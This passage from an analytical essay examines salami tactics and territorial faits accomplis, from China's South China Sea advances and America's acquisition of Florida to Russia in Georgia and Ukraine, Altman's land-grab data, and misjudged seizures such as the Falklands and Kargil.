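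In the latest incident, on 5 December 2026, a Chinese coast guard ship fired its water cannon at one of the largest Philippine patrol vessels, which had approached a Chinese research ship more than 100 nautical miles off Ilocos Norte, a province in northern Luzon. ABC News' *US and Philippines condemn China's use of a water cannon* (2026) notes that this was closer to the main Philippine islands than earlier confrontations over reefs and shoals. The Philippines said the research ship was doing unauthorised research in the Philippine exclusive economic zone, and filed another diplomatic protest. The United States condemned the Chinese action.

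China might begin in roughly this way if it wanted to extend its patrols gradually toward Luzon. One incident is not enough to establish that aim, and this time the Chinese coast guard was protecting a survey, not enclosing a reef. The survey may matter more than the water cannon. Chubb observes that mapping and oceanography have to come before patrols, construction and naval operations, and that Chinese survey ships were working far south of the Paracels in the 1970s, years before China occupied anything there.

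### China's account, and Vietnam's islands

China denies that it is changing the status quo. It claims "indisputable sovereignty" over the islands and their adjacent waters, and its coast guard justified the December incident under China's Coast Guard Law, according to China Daily's *China Coast Guard takes steps after Philippine vessel disrupts marine survey operations* (2026). In the Chinese account, China discovered and used the islands long ago, recovered them from Japan after the Second World War, and then lost many of them from the 1970s onward as Vietnam, the Philippines and Malaysia occupied them one by one. On this view, the neighbours used salami tactics, and China acted late to defend its claims.

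Chinese officials seem to believe that China is the victim of encroachment. Chubb read chronologies and reports that Chinese agencies had written for internal use, and they too present China this way. The 2016 award undermines China's claim to the water, but it did not decide who owned the rocks. China's rivals also got to most of the Spratlys first, which gives its view some support. That view is a weaker defence of China's actions at Mischief Reef, which no country can own as territory because it was naturally under water at high tide.

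Vietnam has meanwhile been building quickly. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a project at a Washington research institute, tracks the reefs by satellite. Its early comparison, *Vietnam's Island Building*, found just over 120 acres of new Vietnamese land in the South China Sea when China had almost 3,000 acres in the Spratlys. By early 2025, Vietnam had 2,236 acres in the Spratlys and China had over 3,500, according to AMTI's *Scaling Up*. Vietnam has since added artificial land to all 21 rocks and submerged reefs it holds there, according to AMTI's *No Islet Left Behind*, and by May 2026 its total had reached 2,771 acres, according to Baird Maritime's *Vietnam adds hundreds of acres in South China Sea island-building*. New satellite images show harbours and airstrips, and *Could Vietnam’s new South China Sea bases open a ‘Pandora’s box’* (Pollock and Symon, 2026) raises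 the possibility of competitive island-building.

China remains well ahead across the whole sea, with about 5,460 acres. Much of the recent growth is at Antelope Reef in the Paracels, which The Star's *Vietnam expands South China Sea outposts* (2026) describes as probably now the largest island in the South China Sea. China has held the Paracels since 1974, so here too it was building on a reef it already controlled.

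The other governments have mostly left Vietnam alone. Manila, which claims many of the same reefs, has complained far less about Vietnamese dredging than about Chinese dredging, and China has protested Vietnam's work but has not sent ships to stop it. The greater alarm over Chinese islands therefore comes from fear of what China will take next, not from the amount of sand dredged. Because of Mischief Reef and Scarborough Shoal, people in Manila expect China to use its bases to drive Filipinos off other reefs, but few expect the same of Vietnam.

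### Chubb's count, and the question of a plan

Chubb has tried to measure the Chinese advance as a whole. He counts an act as assertive if it strengthens a state's position in the dispute, and sorts such acts into four types. Declarative acts are verbal or legal claims. Demonstrative acts, such as patrols, surveys and construction, exercise control without confronting anyone. Coercive acts threaten or punish a rival. The fourth type, the use of force, includes seizing a disputed feature. Chubb drew on internal Chinese chronologies and the yearbooks of maritime agencies to avoid overcounting acts in recent years, when the press was paying more attention.

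He found 132 cases between 1970 and 2015 in which China did something new, or acted more often or over a wider area than in the year before. Only four years had no such case, the last being 1990. In more than a third of the cases, the new behaviour was still going on at the end of the period, which is the best evidence that the steps accumulated.

China averaged about 1.8 new moves a year in ordinary times and between 3.0 and 5.1 a year in four surges, which began in 1973, 1987, 1992 and 2007. The first three surges lasted two or three years each, and the fourth was still under way when the data ended. China also turned to coercion more often in the fourth surge. It made 19 new coercive moves in the nine years from 2007, compared with 13 in the previous 37 years.

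The count includes each change once, whatever its size, so a diplomatic note can count as much as an artificial island. The years from 2013 to 2015, when China created nearly all its Spratly land, look unremarkable, with an average of 5.3 cases a year. The series also does not record how the other side responded, so we cannot use it to determine whether China kept its steps small to avoid retaliation.

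Chubb cites an official guideline from around 2007 that called for uniting the defence of maritime rights with the maintenance of stability. He explains this as advancing China's claims only as far as possible without setting off instability. He also cites an internal advisory report that recommended more patrols to "maintain the dispute and highlight presence". Limiting advances to what neighbouring countries will tolerate fits the theory of salami tactics.

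It is harder to tell whether China had a plan. Some analysts have blamed its advance on competition between its maritime agencies for money and prestige. Chubb thinks the advance since 2007 has gone on too long, and through too many changes of leader, for that to be the main explanation. He regards the first three surges as largely opportunistic. China moved into the Paracels as America was leaving Vietnam, and took Mischief Reef after the Soviet collapse and the American withdrawal from the Philippines.

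China prepared longer for the fourth surge. In October 2000 the government set aside 1.6 billion yuan for 13 large patrol ships, the first of which arrived in 2004. Regular patrols began in the East China Sea in 2006 and the South China Sea in 2007. The government planned to have ships in the area, and they were there in 2012 when a Philippine crew gave China an opportunity by trying to arrest Chinese fishermen at Scarborough Shoal. Nobody ordering the ships could have foreseen that incident, but Maass's definition requires only broad ambitions, not a timetable, so the surge was planned enough to meet it.

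Chubb warns against reading too much strategy into each move. China may be pursuing a long-standing goal of administering these waters and giving little thought to American credibility. If the advance is a settled policy, a defender who tries to prevent the next step is engaged in compellence, even if no one has yet lost anything new, because the defender is asking Beijing to abandon a course it is already on.

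### Was there an American commitment to wear away?

Schelling's account concerns a defender whose promise to fight loses force. The United States had made no such promise about the seven reefs. It has never taken a position on who owns the Spratlys, and it has no defence treaty with Vietnam, which China fought in 1988. Its 1951 treaty with the Philippines covers armed attacks on Philippine territory and on Philippine forces, ships and aircraft in the Pacific. But the Philippines did not formally claim its part of the Spratlys until 1978, and the United States did not treat that claim as enlarging the territory it had agreed to defend. In any case, no Filipinos were on Mischief Reef when China arrived, and the dredging involved no armed attack.

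China's island-building in the Spratlys eroded no American commitment, because the United States had not pledged to prevent it. The United States did have an interest in open sea lanes and peaceful settlement, and it disliked what China was doing. The island-building also transferred no reef from one state to another, but in about two years it made China's existing positions far more useful. Maass's definition requires gains at a rival's expense but no prior pledge, so Mischief Reef in 1994 and Scarborough Shoal in 2012 are good examples of slices. The islands are better described as China's use of slices it already had, though they now help it keep more ships near the places it might take next.

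The United States has made its pledge firmer as China has advanced, whereas the parent in Schelling's story concedes a little more each time. In 2019 the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, said publicly that the treaty applied to armed attacks on Philippine forces, aircraft and public vessels in the South China Sea. In 2023 the two governments specified that this included coast guard vessels.

The pledge still applies only to armed attacks, and it protects Filipino ships and crews but not the shoals themselves. Years of blocking, ramming and water cannon use have stayed below that threshold, as did the boarding in June 2024. China could advance at Scarborough Shoal without challenging the pledge. If its patrols become dense enough to keep Philippine vessels away, there will be no Philippine ships at the shoal to attack.

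## How did the United States take Florida, and Russia parts of Georgia and Ukraine?

The United States in Florida and Russia in Georgia and Ukraine took land where people lived, unlike Mischief Reef, which was uninhabited when China arrived. Some of those people could be persuaded to ask for the takeover or take part in it. Maass uses these two cases, two centuries apart, to illustrate the model in *Salami Tactics*. He argues that both met the model's conditions, above all that the rival could retaliate only with great harm to itself and little chance of success.

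### Baton Rouge and Mobile

In 1810 Spanish Florida stretched along the Gulf coast as far as the Mississippi. American farmers inland depended on rivers that reached the sea through West Florida. When the United States bought Louisiana from France in 1803, President Thomas Jefferson claimed that the purchase included the coast as far east as the Perdido River. Spain still governed this area, and France would not support the claim.

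James Madison, who succeeded Jefferson in 1809, at first stayed out of the colony's affairs. According to *The Origins of the Monroe Doctrine Revisited* (Belko, 2011), this changed in June 1810, when news of a revolt in Venezuela reached Washington and Spain's empire seemed to be breaking up. Madison met William Claiborne, governor of the neighbouring Orleans Territory, and they recruited William Wykoff, a leading resident of the Baton Rouge area. Claiborne wrote to Wykoff in confidence that it would be "more pleasing" if the inhabitants asked the United States to take possession. He asked whether Wykoff could obtain such a request, and suggested a convention of elected delegates.

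The settlers held a convention in July. Thirteen of its 14 members had been born in the United States, and Claiborne had recommended four of them to Wykoff. Madison had the governor of the Mississippi Territory prepare his militia. He also had officials stop a group of Americans from raiding Mobile on their own, because a raid would have spoiled the appearance of a voluntary request. In September the rebels seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge. They declared independence, which Claiborne had ruled out, but within days they asked the United States to annex them.

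Madison announced the annexation on 27 October in *Proclamation 16*. He wrote that the territory had belonged to the United States since 1803 and that a crisis there now endangered neighboring American territory. He also wrote that it would still be open to "fair and friendly negotiation" in American hands. The proclamation covered the whole coast to the Perdido, but American troops left the Spanish garrison at Mobile alone until April 1813, when it surrendered without a fight.

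Spain could do little about either step. Its king was a prisoner in France, French armies occupied most of the country, and its colonies were in revolt. The first step made the Spanish governor of West Florida, Vicente Folch, fear that American raiders would soon overrun Mobile and Pensacola as well. In December 1810 he therefore offered to surrender both if Washington would protect the rest of the province (Stagg 2006, *George Mathews and John McKee*). The offer came to nothing after Havana and Mexico sent help.

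### Amelia Island, and who gave the orders

Madison's agent in East Florida was George Mathews, a former governor of Georgia. In March 1812 Mathews gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, who called themselves "Patriots" and seized the town of Fernandina on Amelia Island, just south of the Georgia border. Britain protested, and the administration disowned him. In the *Letter of James Monroe, Secretary of State, to George Matthews* (4 April 1812), Monroe reminded Mathews that he could take East Florida only if the Spanish authorities offered it or another foreign power tried to seize it. Neither had happened, so Monroe revoked Mathews's powers, but he praised his "integrity and zeal".

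Maass regards this as plausible deniability. Madison told the governor of Georgia, who took over from Mathews, not to force the Patriots to hand anything back to Spain. He later let the governor use a Spanish refusal of amnesty as a reason to delay. Stagg, the editor of Madison's papers, thinks Mathews and his colleague John McKee departed from the administration's policy far more than they followed it. Mathews was also planning to buy land in Florida for himself from a British trading firm.

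Madison's private letters support Stagg on this point. On 24 April he wrote to Jefferson that Mathews had been "playing a strange comedy in the face of common sense" (reproduced on the blog 1812now, 2012). He had little reason to keep up a pretence with Jefferson. Mathews most likely exceeded his orders, and Madison then tried to keep what Mathews had gained. That still fits Schelling's idea of a probe, since a government can disown a trespass just as easily whether or not it ordered it.

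The venture failed anyway. The Patriots never captured St Augustine, the colony's capital, and American troops withdrew in 1813, though HistoryNet notes that the fighting along the border lasted two years. Few Floridians had supported Mathews, whereas most of the leading settlers around Baton Rouge were already American.

### Jackson's forts and the treaty of 1819

In March 1818 General Andrew Jackson entered Florida with more than 1,000 men to fight the Seminoles, whom Americans blamed for raids into Georgia. He captured the Spanish forts at St Marks and Pensacola against little resistance and executed two British subjects. He also ordered the capture of St Augustine, but Monroe, now president, cancelled the order.

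Monroe said Jackson had exceeded his instructions, and agreed to return the forts. Jackson later insisted he had secret approval, which Monroe denied. *Monroe Agonistes* describes the secretary of state, John Quincy Adams, as bewildered by the news. But the administration quickly made use of what Jackson had done. In November Monroe told Congress that where Spain could not maintain its authority, its jurisdiction "for the time necessarily" ceased. According to Florida Trend's *How We Got Florida*, Adams told Madrid to control Florida or cede it, and warned that after another attack the United States might not give it back.

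The United States returned the forts, so Jackson's campaign, unlike the annexations of 1810 and 1813, gained it no land. The campaign did prove that the United States could take Florida whenever it liked. Spain gave up the rest of Florida, by far the largest part, in response to the demand "Control it or cede it", which makes the cession a case of compellence. Hitler gained the Sudetenland in a similar way. Maass counts the whole process as salami tactics, but Baton Rouge and Mobile fit the definition much better than the cession.

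Jackson may also have mattered less than his reputation suggests. In *Diary Entries on the Seminole Campaign*, Adams recorded the Spanish minister, Luis de Onís, saying in 1818 that he could have concluded a satisfactory treaty but for "this unfortunate incident". The French minister told Adams that Spain would cede the Floridas in return for settling American citizens' claims. Spain was evidently preparing to give up the colony, and the campaign perhaps affected the terms of the cession more than whether it happened.

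A war over Florida would have put the rest of Spain's empire at risk. Rebels had won victories from Venezuela to Chile in 1816 and 1817, and Adams threatened to recognise the new republics. Spain hoped for help from the other European monarchies, but in October 1818 the British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, got them to agree to refuse Spain military aid.

In the treaty of 22 February 1819, the United States gave up its claim to Texas in return for Florida, accepted a boundary running to the Pacific, and agreed to pay up to $5 million of its own citizens' claims against Spain. Onís wanted a boundary that would "leave no room for dispute", so Spain was trading a colony it could not hold for a promise that the United States would not take more land. But only six years later Adams, by then president, told his envoy in newly independent Mexico to ask about moving the border west, and in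 1845 the United States annexed Texas.

### Georgia and the moving fences

Abkhazia and South Ossetia broke away from Georgia in wars in the early 1990s, and Russian peacekeepers stayed in both. Russia subsidised the South Ossetian government, influenced its security forces and gave Russian passports to residents, whom it could later claim to protect. On the night of 7 August 2008, after attacks by separatists, Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili, ordered an assault on the South Ossetian capital. Russian troops entered South Ossetia and Abkhazia, defeated the Georgian army in five days and took control of them. Russia recognised both regions as independent states two weeks later.

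The American response was mild. President George W. Bush condemned Russia, flew a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and sent humanitarian aid. The United States had spent 45 years trying to avoid a military confrontation with Russia, and his defence secretary, Robert Gates, saw no reason to change that. Saakashvili's assault let Moscow present the war as self-defence. In 2009 an inquiry for the European Union concluded that Georgia had started the open fighting without legal justification, but that much of the Russian response went far beyond reasonable defence.

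Whether the war was a small enough step to count as salami tactics depends on who is considered the defender. Maass treats the United States as Russia's rival, and the loss to American interests was small. But the war looked like an invasion to Georgia, whose army fought and was beaten, and which lost control of about a fifth of its territory.

The fences that followed fit the definition of salami tactics much more closely. Russian and South Ossetian guards have built fences, dug ditches and put up signs along the edge of South Ossetia, and have sometimes moved the line forward at night. Georgians call this "borderization". In 2013 a fence cut an elderly farmer in the village of Khurvaleti off from the rest of Georgia. In 2015 new signs left about a mile of an oil pipeline on the South Ossetian side. To undo any of these moves, Georgian police would have to confront Russian border guards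 over a small piece of land.

The fences have changed daily life more than territory. DFWatch's *Georgia demands release of detainees at Ergneti talks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two sides still held "diametrically opposed" positions on borderization. South Ossetian officials said five Georgian residents had crossed the line since late July. They expelled three and were still investigating two hunters who had wandered across. Official crossing points open three or four days a week. After more than 15 years, the fences have not brought Russia much new land, so they look more like a way to secure its 2008 gains than a gradual advance on Tbilisi.

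### Crimea and the Donbas

In February 2014 protesters in Kyiv forced out Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, who had declined to sign an agreement with the European Union. This appears to have surprised Vladimir Putin. Within days, soldiers without insignia seized Crimea's parliament and airports, surrounded Ukrainian bases and set up checkpoints on the roads to the mainland. Putin suggested they were local self-defence groups who might have bought their uniforms in shops. He admitted only afterwards that Russian servicemen had backed them.

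Ukraine's interim government, which was only days old, told its troops not to resist because it had no promise of American military help and feared giving Russia an excuse for a wider invasion. Officially, 97 percent voted to join Russia in a March referendum, on a turnout of 83 percent, but the ballot had no option to keep things as they were. A Russian government council accidentally revealed figures suggesting that turnout was about 30 percent and that only 50 to 60 percent of those voters were in favour. Russia annexed Crimea two days after the vote.

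In April armed men seized government buildings in Donetsk and Luhansk, the two regions that make up the Donbas. This time Ukraine fought, and by summer its forces had recaptured several towns. Russia then sent in regular troops to save the separatists, though Putin denied that any Russian units were there. By early 2015 the front had settled, leaving the separatists with about a third of the two regions.

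Crimea was a much cleaner fait accompli than the Donbas. Russia already had a naval base and many sympathisers in Crimea, and it seized the peninsula before Ukraine could organise a defence. In the Donbas, it started with weaker proxies and gave Ukraine time to respond.

### Acting in the expectation of punishment

Putin may have hoped for little retaliation in 2008, but annexing Crimea openly violated international law and came less than six years after the war in Georgia. Maass thinks Putin probably expected sanctions. This case fits the model's second scenario, in which a challenger that expects punishment may still go ahead if the prize is valuable and nobody is likely to reverse the seizure.

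Suppose, with invented numbers, that Crimea and any gains that might follow were worth 10 to Russia, that Russia lost 1 in taking it, and that retaliation had a 5 percent chance of reversing the annexation. Russia would expect to keep 9.5, or 8.5 after subtracting that loss, so the seizure would have been a mistake only if the punishment did more than 8.5 in harm. If retaliation had a 50 percent chance of reversing the annexation, a punishment of just over 4 would have been enough.

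Crimea was valuable to Putin. Taking it secured the naval base at Sevastopol, which Russia had been leasing, and the conflict stalled Ukraine's progress toward NATO. His approval rating rose by about 20 points to more than 80 percent. But the other members of the G8 group of large economies suspended Russia, and the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions in stages. By the end of 2015 the Russian prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, put the damage at more than $100 billion. We cannot infer from that figure what Putin expected in March 2014, because oil was still selling for about $100 a barrel that August, and the later collapse in its price made the sanctions hurt more.

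The second scenario explains Putin's choice better than it explains the West's. In Maass's inequality, a defender gains from retaliating only if it reverses the seizure. If the chance of that was as low as 5 percent, the sanctions would have been worth imposing only if they cost Western countries almost nothing. But European exporters lost some trade, especially after Russia banned many of their food products. Western governments presumably also wanted to discourage the next seizure, even if Crimea stayed Russian, and the model leaves out that motive.

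### Two cases chosen to fit

Maass picked Florida and Russia because both matched the model's assumptions but differed in almost every other way. The Florida case shows that a state can use salami tactics without nuclear weapons, and that a democracy can use them. The letters to Wykoff also show officials deliberately arranging a local request, which is better evidence for the mechanism than the outcome alone.

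We cannot tell from these two cases how often the tactic works, or whether Maass's conditions cause it to work. We would need cases where the conditions were present but a state held back, or where they were absent but it tried anyway. Maass acknowledges the first of these gaps and leaves it to later research. Russia's records are also closed, so the account of Putin's reasoning rests largely on his public statements, which were often false.

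The United States sent agents into both East and West Florida with similar instructions, and Russia tried to use local forces in both Crimea and the Donbas. In each pair, the challenger succeeded quickly where it already had strong local support and the defender had little time to react. But the places also differed in other ways, and there are only two pairs to compare.

### The invasion of 2022

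On 24 February 2022, a few months after Maass's article appeared, Russia attacked Ukraine from the north, east and south and tried to take Kyiv. This was an invasion by the definition used here, because its success depended on defeating or replacing the Ukrainian government. People disagree about how it relates to Russia's earlier steps.

One reading is that the West encouraged Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine by accepting its earlier steps. Bush did almost nothing about Georgia in 2008, and Obama, who said of Crimea that "we don't need a war", refused to send Ukraine lethal weapons. Germany later supported Nord Stream 2, a second pair of gas pipelines from Russia. Putin could reasonably have concluded that the West would complain, impose sanctions it could afford, and adjust. Russian planners also seem to have assumed that the government in Kyiv would collapse quickly, which suggests that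 they expected something like Crimea on a larger scale.

The other reading is that Russia invaded because small seizures had stopped working. The front in the Donbas had barely moved since 2015. Ukraine had rebuilt its army with Western training and written the goal of joining NATO into its constitution. The seizures of 2014 had also removed many of the voters most sympathetic to Moscow from Ukrainian elections. Russia was losing influence over the rest of Ukraine, and taking another strip of the Donbas would not have changed that.

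Events just before the invasion favour the second reading. In January 2022 President Joe Biden said publicly that the allies might argue over how to respond to a "minor incursion". On 21 February Putin recognised the separatist republics and ordered troops into them. He could have stopped there and left the allies to argue. Three days later he launched a full invasion, apparently because a small step would no longer get him what he wanted. The earlier acceptance may still help explain why he thought a full invasion would succeed.

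The invasion also brought a much larger response. Inkstick Media's *Beneath the State* cites the flow of American weapons to Ukraine as evidence of hard limits on how much a challenger can take at once. That seems right, though the United States did not send troops to fight. Biden had ruled this out in December 2021, for much the same reason Gates and Obama had given. The biggest change was in Ukraine, which had ordered its soldiers in Crimea not to shoot but now fought for its capital.

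### The territorial question in late 2026

In September 2022 Russia declared that it had annexed four more Ukrainian regions, including Donetsk and Luhansk, though it did not fully control them. It still wants the part of the Donbas that its army has failed to take in almost five years of fighting. That part covers about 5,200 square kilometres, according to The Moscow Times' *Украина отвергла предложение Трампа о пересмотре границ Донбасса* (2026), a report on Ukraine's rejection of an American proposal to redraw the boundaries of Donetsk and Luhansk.

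The United States has tried several ways around the problem. In October it reportedly proposed a demilitarised zone in the Donbas. Under the outline described in Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026), Ukraine would give up its bid for NATO in exchange for investment and membership of the European Union, and Russia would get some relief from sanctions. The proposal to redraw the boundaries came up around the time of talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that nobody had raised the idea before, according to The Irish Times' *Ukraine Donbas ask signals potential shift in Washington’s negotiation tactics* (2026). It presumably appealed because Russia could say it had all of Donetsk and Luhansk without Ukraine having to withdraw from more land.

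At Abu Dhabi, Russia still demanded the rest of Donetsk, and its delegates wanted to discuss Europe's security order more than a ceasefire (Zoria (2026), in *Day one in Abu Dhabi*). Zelensky said that Russia had claimed to hold land that Ukraine still controlled, and that the Americans had confirmed the Ukrainian account (Vivdych (2026), in *Russia claimed in Abu Dhabi to hold Donbas land Ukraine controls*). Russia and Ukraine did agree to exchange prisoners. On 4 December American, European and Ukrainian officials met to prepare for further talks with Russia, and the European Commission called them "fully aligned" (Fenbert (2026), in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*).

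Russia is now demanding this land rather than seizing it, and Ukraine has strong reasons to refuse. The part of Donetsk that Ukraine still holds includes some of its best fortified positions, and giving them up would make any later attack easier. Russia also could not credibly promise to stop at the new line, as with the river crossing in Fearon's example.

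## How often do small seizures succeed, and when do they fail?

The best evidence on how often small seizures work is Dan Altman's data on states' attempts to take territory from one another since 1918. Small seizures are common, and seizures of islands have almost never led to war. It is harder to find out how many small seizures lasted, and harder still to find out how often one led to another, which matters most for salami tactics.

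### What counts as a land grab

In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman (2018) sorts cases by what the challenger tried to take, because it is hard to observe whether the challenger hoped to avoid a war. He counts an attempt to conquer an entire state as brute force, and an attempt to conquer a small part of one as a "land grab", which he treats as a fait accompli. He classifies cases where a state hands over territory under threat as coercion.

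"Small" here means small relative to the victim. Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990 counts as brute force and Russia's seizure of Crimea as a fait accompli, although Crimea is larger than Kuwait. This makes sense because a government can still decide whether to fight after losing a province, but mostly can't after losing its whole country. But a rule based on size can misclassify the seizure of a province as a fait accompli when the attacker sent in its army fully expecting a war.

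*By fait accompli, not coercion* (Altman 2017) reports 112 land grabs between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 publicly declared threats that led a state to cede territory. Maass cites the resulting ratio of about nine to one. This ratio compares the number of gains, not the chances of success. If states had made 20 such threats, coercion would have worked 65 percent of the time, and if they had made 200, 6.5 percent, but the ratio would be the same. The ratio also gives every case equal weight, so a cession as large as the Sudetenland counts the same as the gain of an empty island.

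In his doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) found that two-thirds of land grabs targeted a geographical gray area, meaning either an island awkwardly placed between two countries' main territories or an ambiguous stretch of border. He argues that a challenger can take such places with less risk of war, which fits Schelling's point about unclear thresholds.

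How well it fits depends on how common gray areas are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state might grab any of 100 places, and 20 are gray areas. If two-thirds of land grabs happened in those 20, each gray area was eight times as likely to be seized as each of the other places. But if 67 of the 100 were gray areas, we would expect about two-thirds of land grabs to happen there by chance.

### Has conquest declined?

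*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) disputes the view, held by many scholars, that conquest nearly ended after 1945 because states accepted a norm of territorial integrity, the rule that nobody may change borders by force. Attempts to conquer whole states did become rare. Brandon Colas, an American army officer who used Altman's data, told US Army War College Press in 2022 that there had been four such attempts since 1945, compared with 65 limited land grabs. Before 1945, challengers often started a war and then occupied large territories. Since then they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war, and they have increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

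Altman reasons that a norm against taking territory should have reduced small seizures along with large ones. Seizures of small places with few people and no garrison have not declined, so he concludes that states are avoiding war rather than expansion. The Economist reports that violent bids for territory in Altman's data fall from roughly one a year to almost none without small islands and unpopulated areas.

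A supporter of the norm could reply that a state seizing a disputed rock usually believes it already owns the rock, and so does not think it is breaking the norm. The two explanations are hard to separate because populated land with a settled owner is also the land a defender is most likely to fight for.

### Trying, holding and trying again

Altman's latest data cover 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*. Dividing the earlier 112 seizures by this total would not give a reliable success rate, because the total covers eight more years and includes attempts on whole states. The 112 also presumably include seizures that did not last, since Altman's tally of island grabs includes the Falklands, which Argentina held for ten weeks.

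Altman counted 36 island grabs between 1918 and 2018, and only the one in the Falklands led to war. But a seizure can fail without a war, so this count does not give a success rate. In July 2002, Morocco put about a dozen men on Perejil, an uninhabited rock off its coast that Spain also claims. Spanish commandos removed them within a week, and nobody was hurt. Colas says Altman's research shows that a vigorous military response to a fait accompli in progress is often enough to make it fail.

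Whether a seizure counts as lasting also depends on when researchers check. In 1976 Argentina quietly set up a base on Southern Thule, an uninhabited British island in the far South Atlantic. Britain protested but left the base in place until June 1982, when British forces removed it just after the Falklands War. Researchers would have recorded a success if they checked after five years but a failure if they checked after ten.

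A researcher could not tell from even perfect figures on attempts and how long they lasted whether seizures come in series. A hundred challengers that each took one island and stopped would produce the same total as ten that each took ten, and the success rates could be identical, but only the second group would be using salami tactics. To distinguish the two, the researcher would have to track whether each challenger took more from the same rival after a seizure, and compare this with what challengers did after a seizure failed. Altman's headline counts do not include that comparison.

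It would also be hard to decide which seizures belong to the same series. Eighteen years passed between China's seizures of Mischief Reef and Scarborough Shoal. Russia's moves against Georgia and Ukraine are one series if the rival is the United States, as Maass assumes, but two if the rivals are the countries that lost land. A seizure may also be followed by one from the other side. In 1984 India occupied the heights above the Siachen glacier in Kashmir before Pakistan could, and Pakistani generals later planned the seizure at Kargil partly to threaten India's supply route to the area.

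A long campaign can be risky even when each seizure is likely to succeed. If each has a 90 percent chance of passing without a war, the chance that ten in a row will do so is only about 35 percent. At the rate for islands, one war in 36 seizures, it is about 75 percent. Both calculations assume that the risk stays constant. It would fall if the defender became used to giving way, as the parent does in Schelling's story, and rise if the defender had been keeping track of earlier losses.

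### Why states seize places worth so little

Salami tactics make sense only if the challenger wants the larger goal that the small steps lead to. Many land grabs may have had another purpose. Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the material value of disputed places and the ethnicity of their inhabitants explain little of why states have seized them since 1945. They think people more often seize territory "to be seen seizing it". Military officers do so to win promotion or political office, especially in countries where the armed forces are politically powerful.

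In an endorsement of Altman's book *Taking Territory*, the political scientist Sara McLaughlin Mitchell says it shows that domestic politics drives most conquests today, more than strategic goals or economic value. *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, a Vanderbilt University dissertation, found statistical evidence that domestic turbulence leads to land grabs. It also found that grabs are more likely to escalate when the leaders making them face a high risk of overthrow and have poor information.

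If a general seizes a ridge to advance a career, the seizure need not be a step toward anything larger, so defenders who treat every small grab as a first slice will often be wrong. The general may also care less than the country does about a resulting war, and so take risks that Maass's calculating challenger would avoid. This could help explain Altman's finding that miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945. Such wars can be numerous even if each seizure is unlikely to start one. If a hypothetical 15 percent of Colas's 65 land grabs had led to war, there would have been about ten wars, more than twice the number of attempts to conquer whole states.

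### Four misjudgments

Korea in 1950, Cuba in 1962, the Falklands in 1982 and Kargil in 1999 are among the best-known cases in which a challenger wrongly expected the other side to give way. Of these four, only the Falklands and Kargil were small seizures of territory.

**Korea.** North Korea invaded to conquer all of South Korea, but it meant to present the United States with something closer to a fait accompli. Its leader, Kim Il Sung, assured Stalin that the war would be over in days, with the help of an uprising in the South, before the Americans could intervene. He had some reason to expect American restraint. The United States had withdrawn its combat troops in 1949, and in January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson left South Korea outside the perimeter that he said American forces would defend in the Pacific.

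The uprising never came. President Harry Truman committed aircraft and ships within two days of the attack and ground troops within a week. Kim and Stalin were roughly right about how little Washington valued Korea for its own sake, but they misjudged how it would interpret the attack. Truman later wrote that he had thought of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria, where nobody had stopped the aggressors, who then went on to take more. In Maass's terms, he was responding more to future predation than to the present loss. The size of the attack made this response more likely. The two Koreas had clashed many times along their border in 1949 without bringing American troops back.

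In 1962, the Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba with the Cuban government's agreement, so it took no land. Kofman (2020), in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, describes the deployment as an attempted fait accompli to gain strategic position, the kind he says is usual between modern great powers. Khrushchev decided on it in the spring and planned to reveal the missiles in November, when they would be ready. President John F. Kennedy publicly warned against such weapons on 4 September, but the first missiles were already at sea.

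Khrushchev misjudged both his chances of keeping the secret and Kennedy's willingness to live with the result. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, before they were all finished. The United States could therefore still demand that the Soviets stop, which Schelling thought easier than making an opponent undo what it has already done. But it also had to get the missiles already in Cuba removed. Kennedy's own warning had made it harder for him to accept the missiles, and on the first day of the crisis he told his advisers he should have said in September that he did not care. Khrushchev still gained Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba and his secret agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey.

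Argentine troops landed on the Falklands on 2 April 1982 and overwhelmed a small garrison of British marines, taking care not to kill any of them. Argentina's military government expected Britain to protest and then negotiate, and the United States to stay neutral. The islands had about 1,800 inhabitants and lay 8,000 miles from Britain, which had announced that it would withdraw its one naval patrol ship in the area. Britain had also tolerated an Argentine base on Southern Thule for more than five years, and Argentina may have wrongly concluded from this that it would tolerate another seizure.

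Britain sent a fleet and recaptured the Falklands by 14 June, and about 900 people died in the war. Kofman cites this as a case where leaders miscalculated because they believed the other side would not fight, even though they did not think they had a military advantage. He adds that the British navy arguably did not expect to be sent either. The islanders were British and wanted to remain so, which made the Falklands very different from an empty rock like Southern Thule. Argentina also acted too early. Britain had just agreed to sell one of its two aircraft carriers to Australia, and a year or two later it might not have been able to send such a fleet.

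The Argentine government had its own reasons to hurry. Large crowds protested against it in Buenos Aires on 30 March, and three days later crowds celebrated the landing. The landing's popularity made it hard for the government to accept the compromises American mediators proposed.

By 2018, as Altman noted, nuclear powers had fought each other only twice, over Zhenbao Island on the Chinese–Soviet border in 1969 and at Kargil in 1999. In the winter before the Kargil fighting, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain posts overlooking the highway that supplies Indian forces farther north. Indian troops had left the posts because of the cold, and India did not discover the occupation until May.

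The Pakistani generals who planned the operation thought India could not retake the heights and would not dare widen the war, since both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before. They also expected foreign governments to press for a ceasefire that would leave Pakistan in place. India attacked uphill with infantry, artillery and aircraft, but kept its forces on its own side of the line. Foreign governments blamed Pakistan, and on 4 July its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed in Washington to withdraw.

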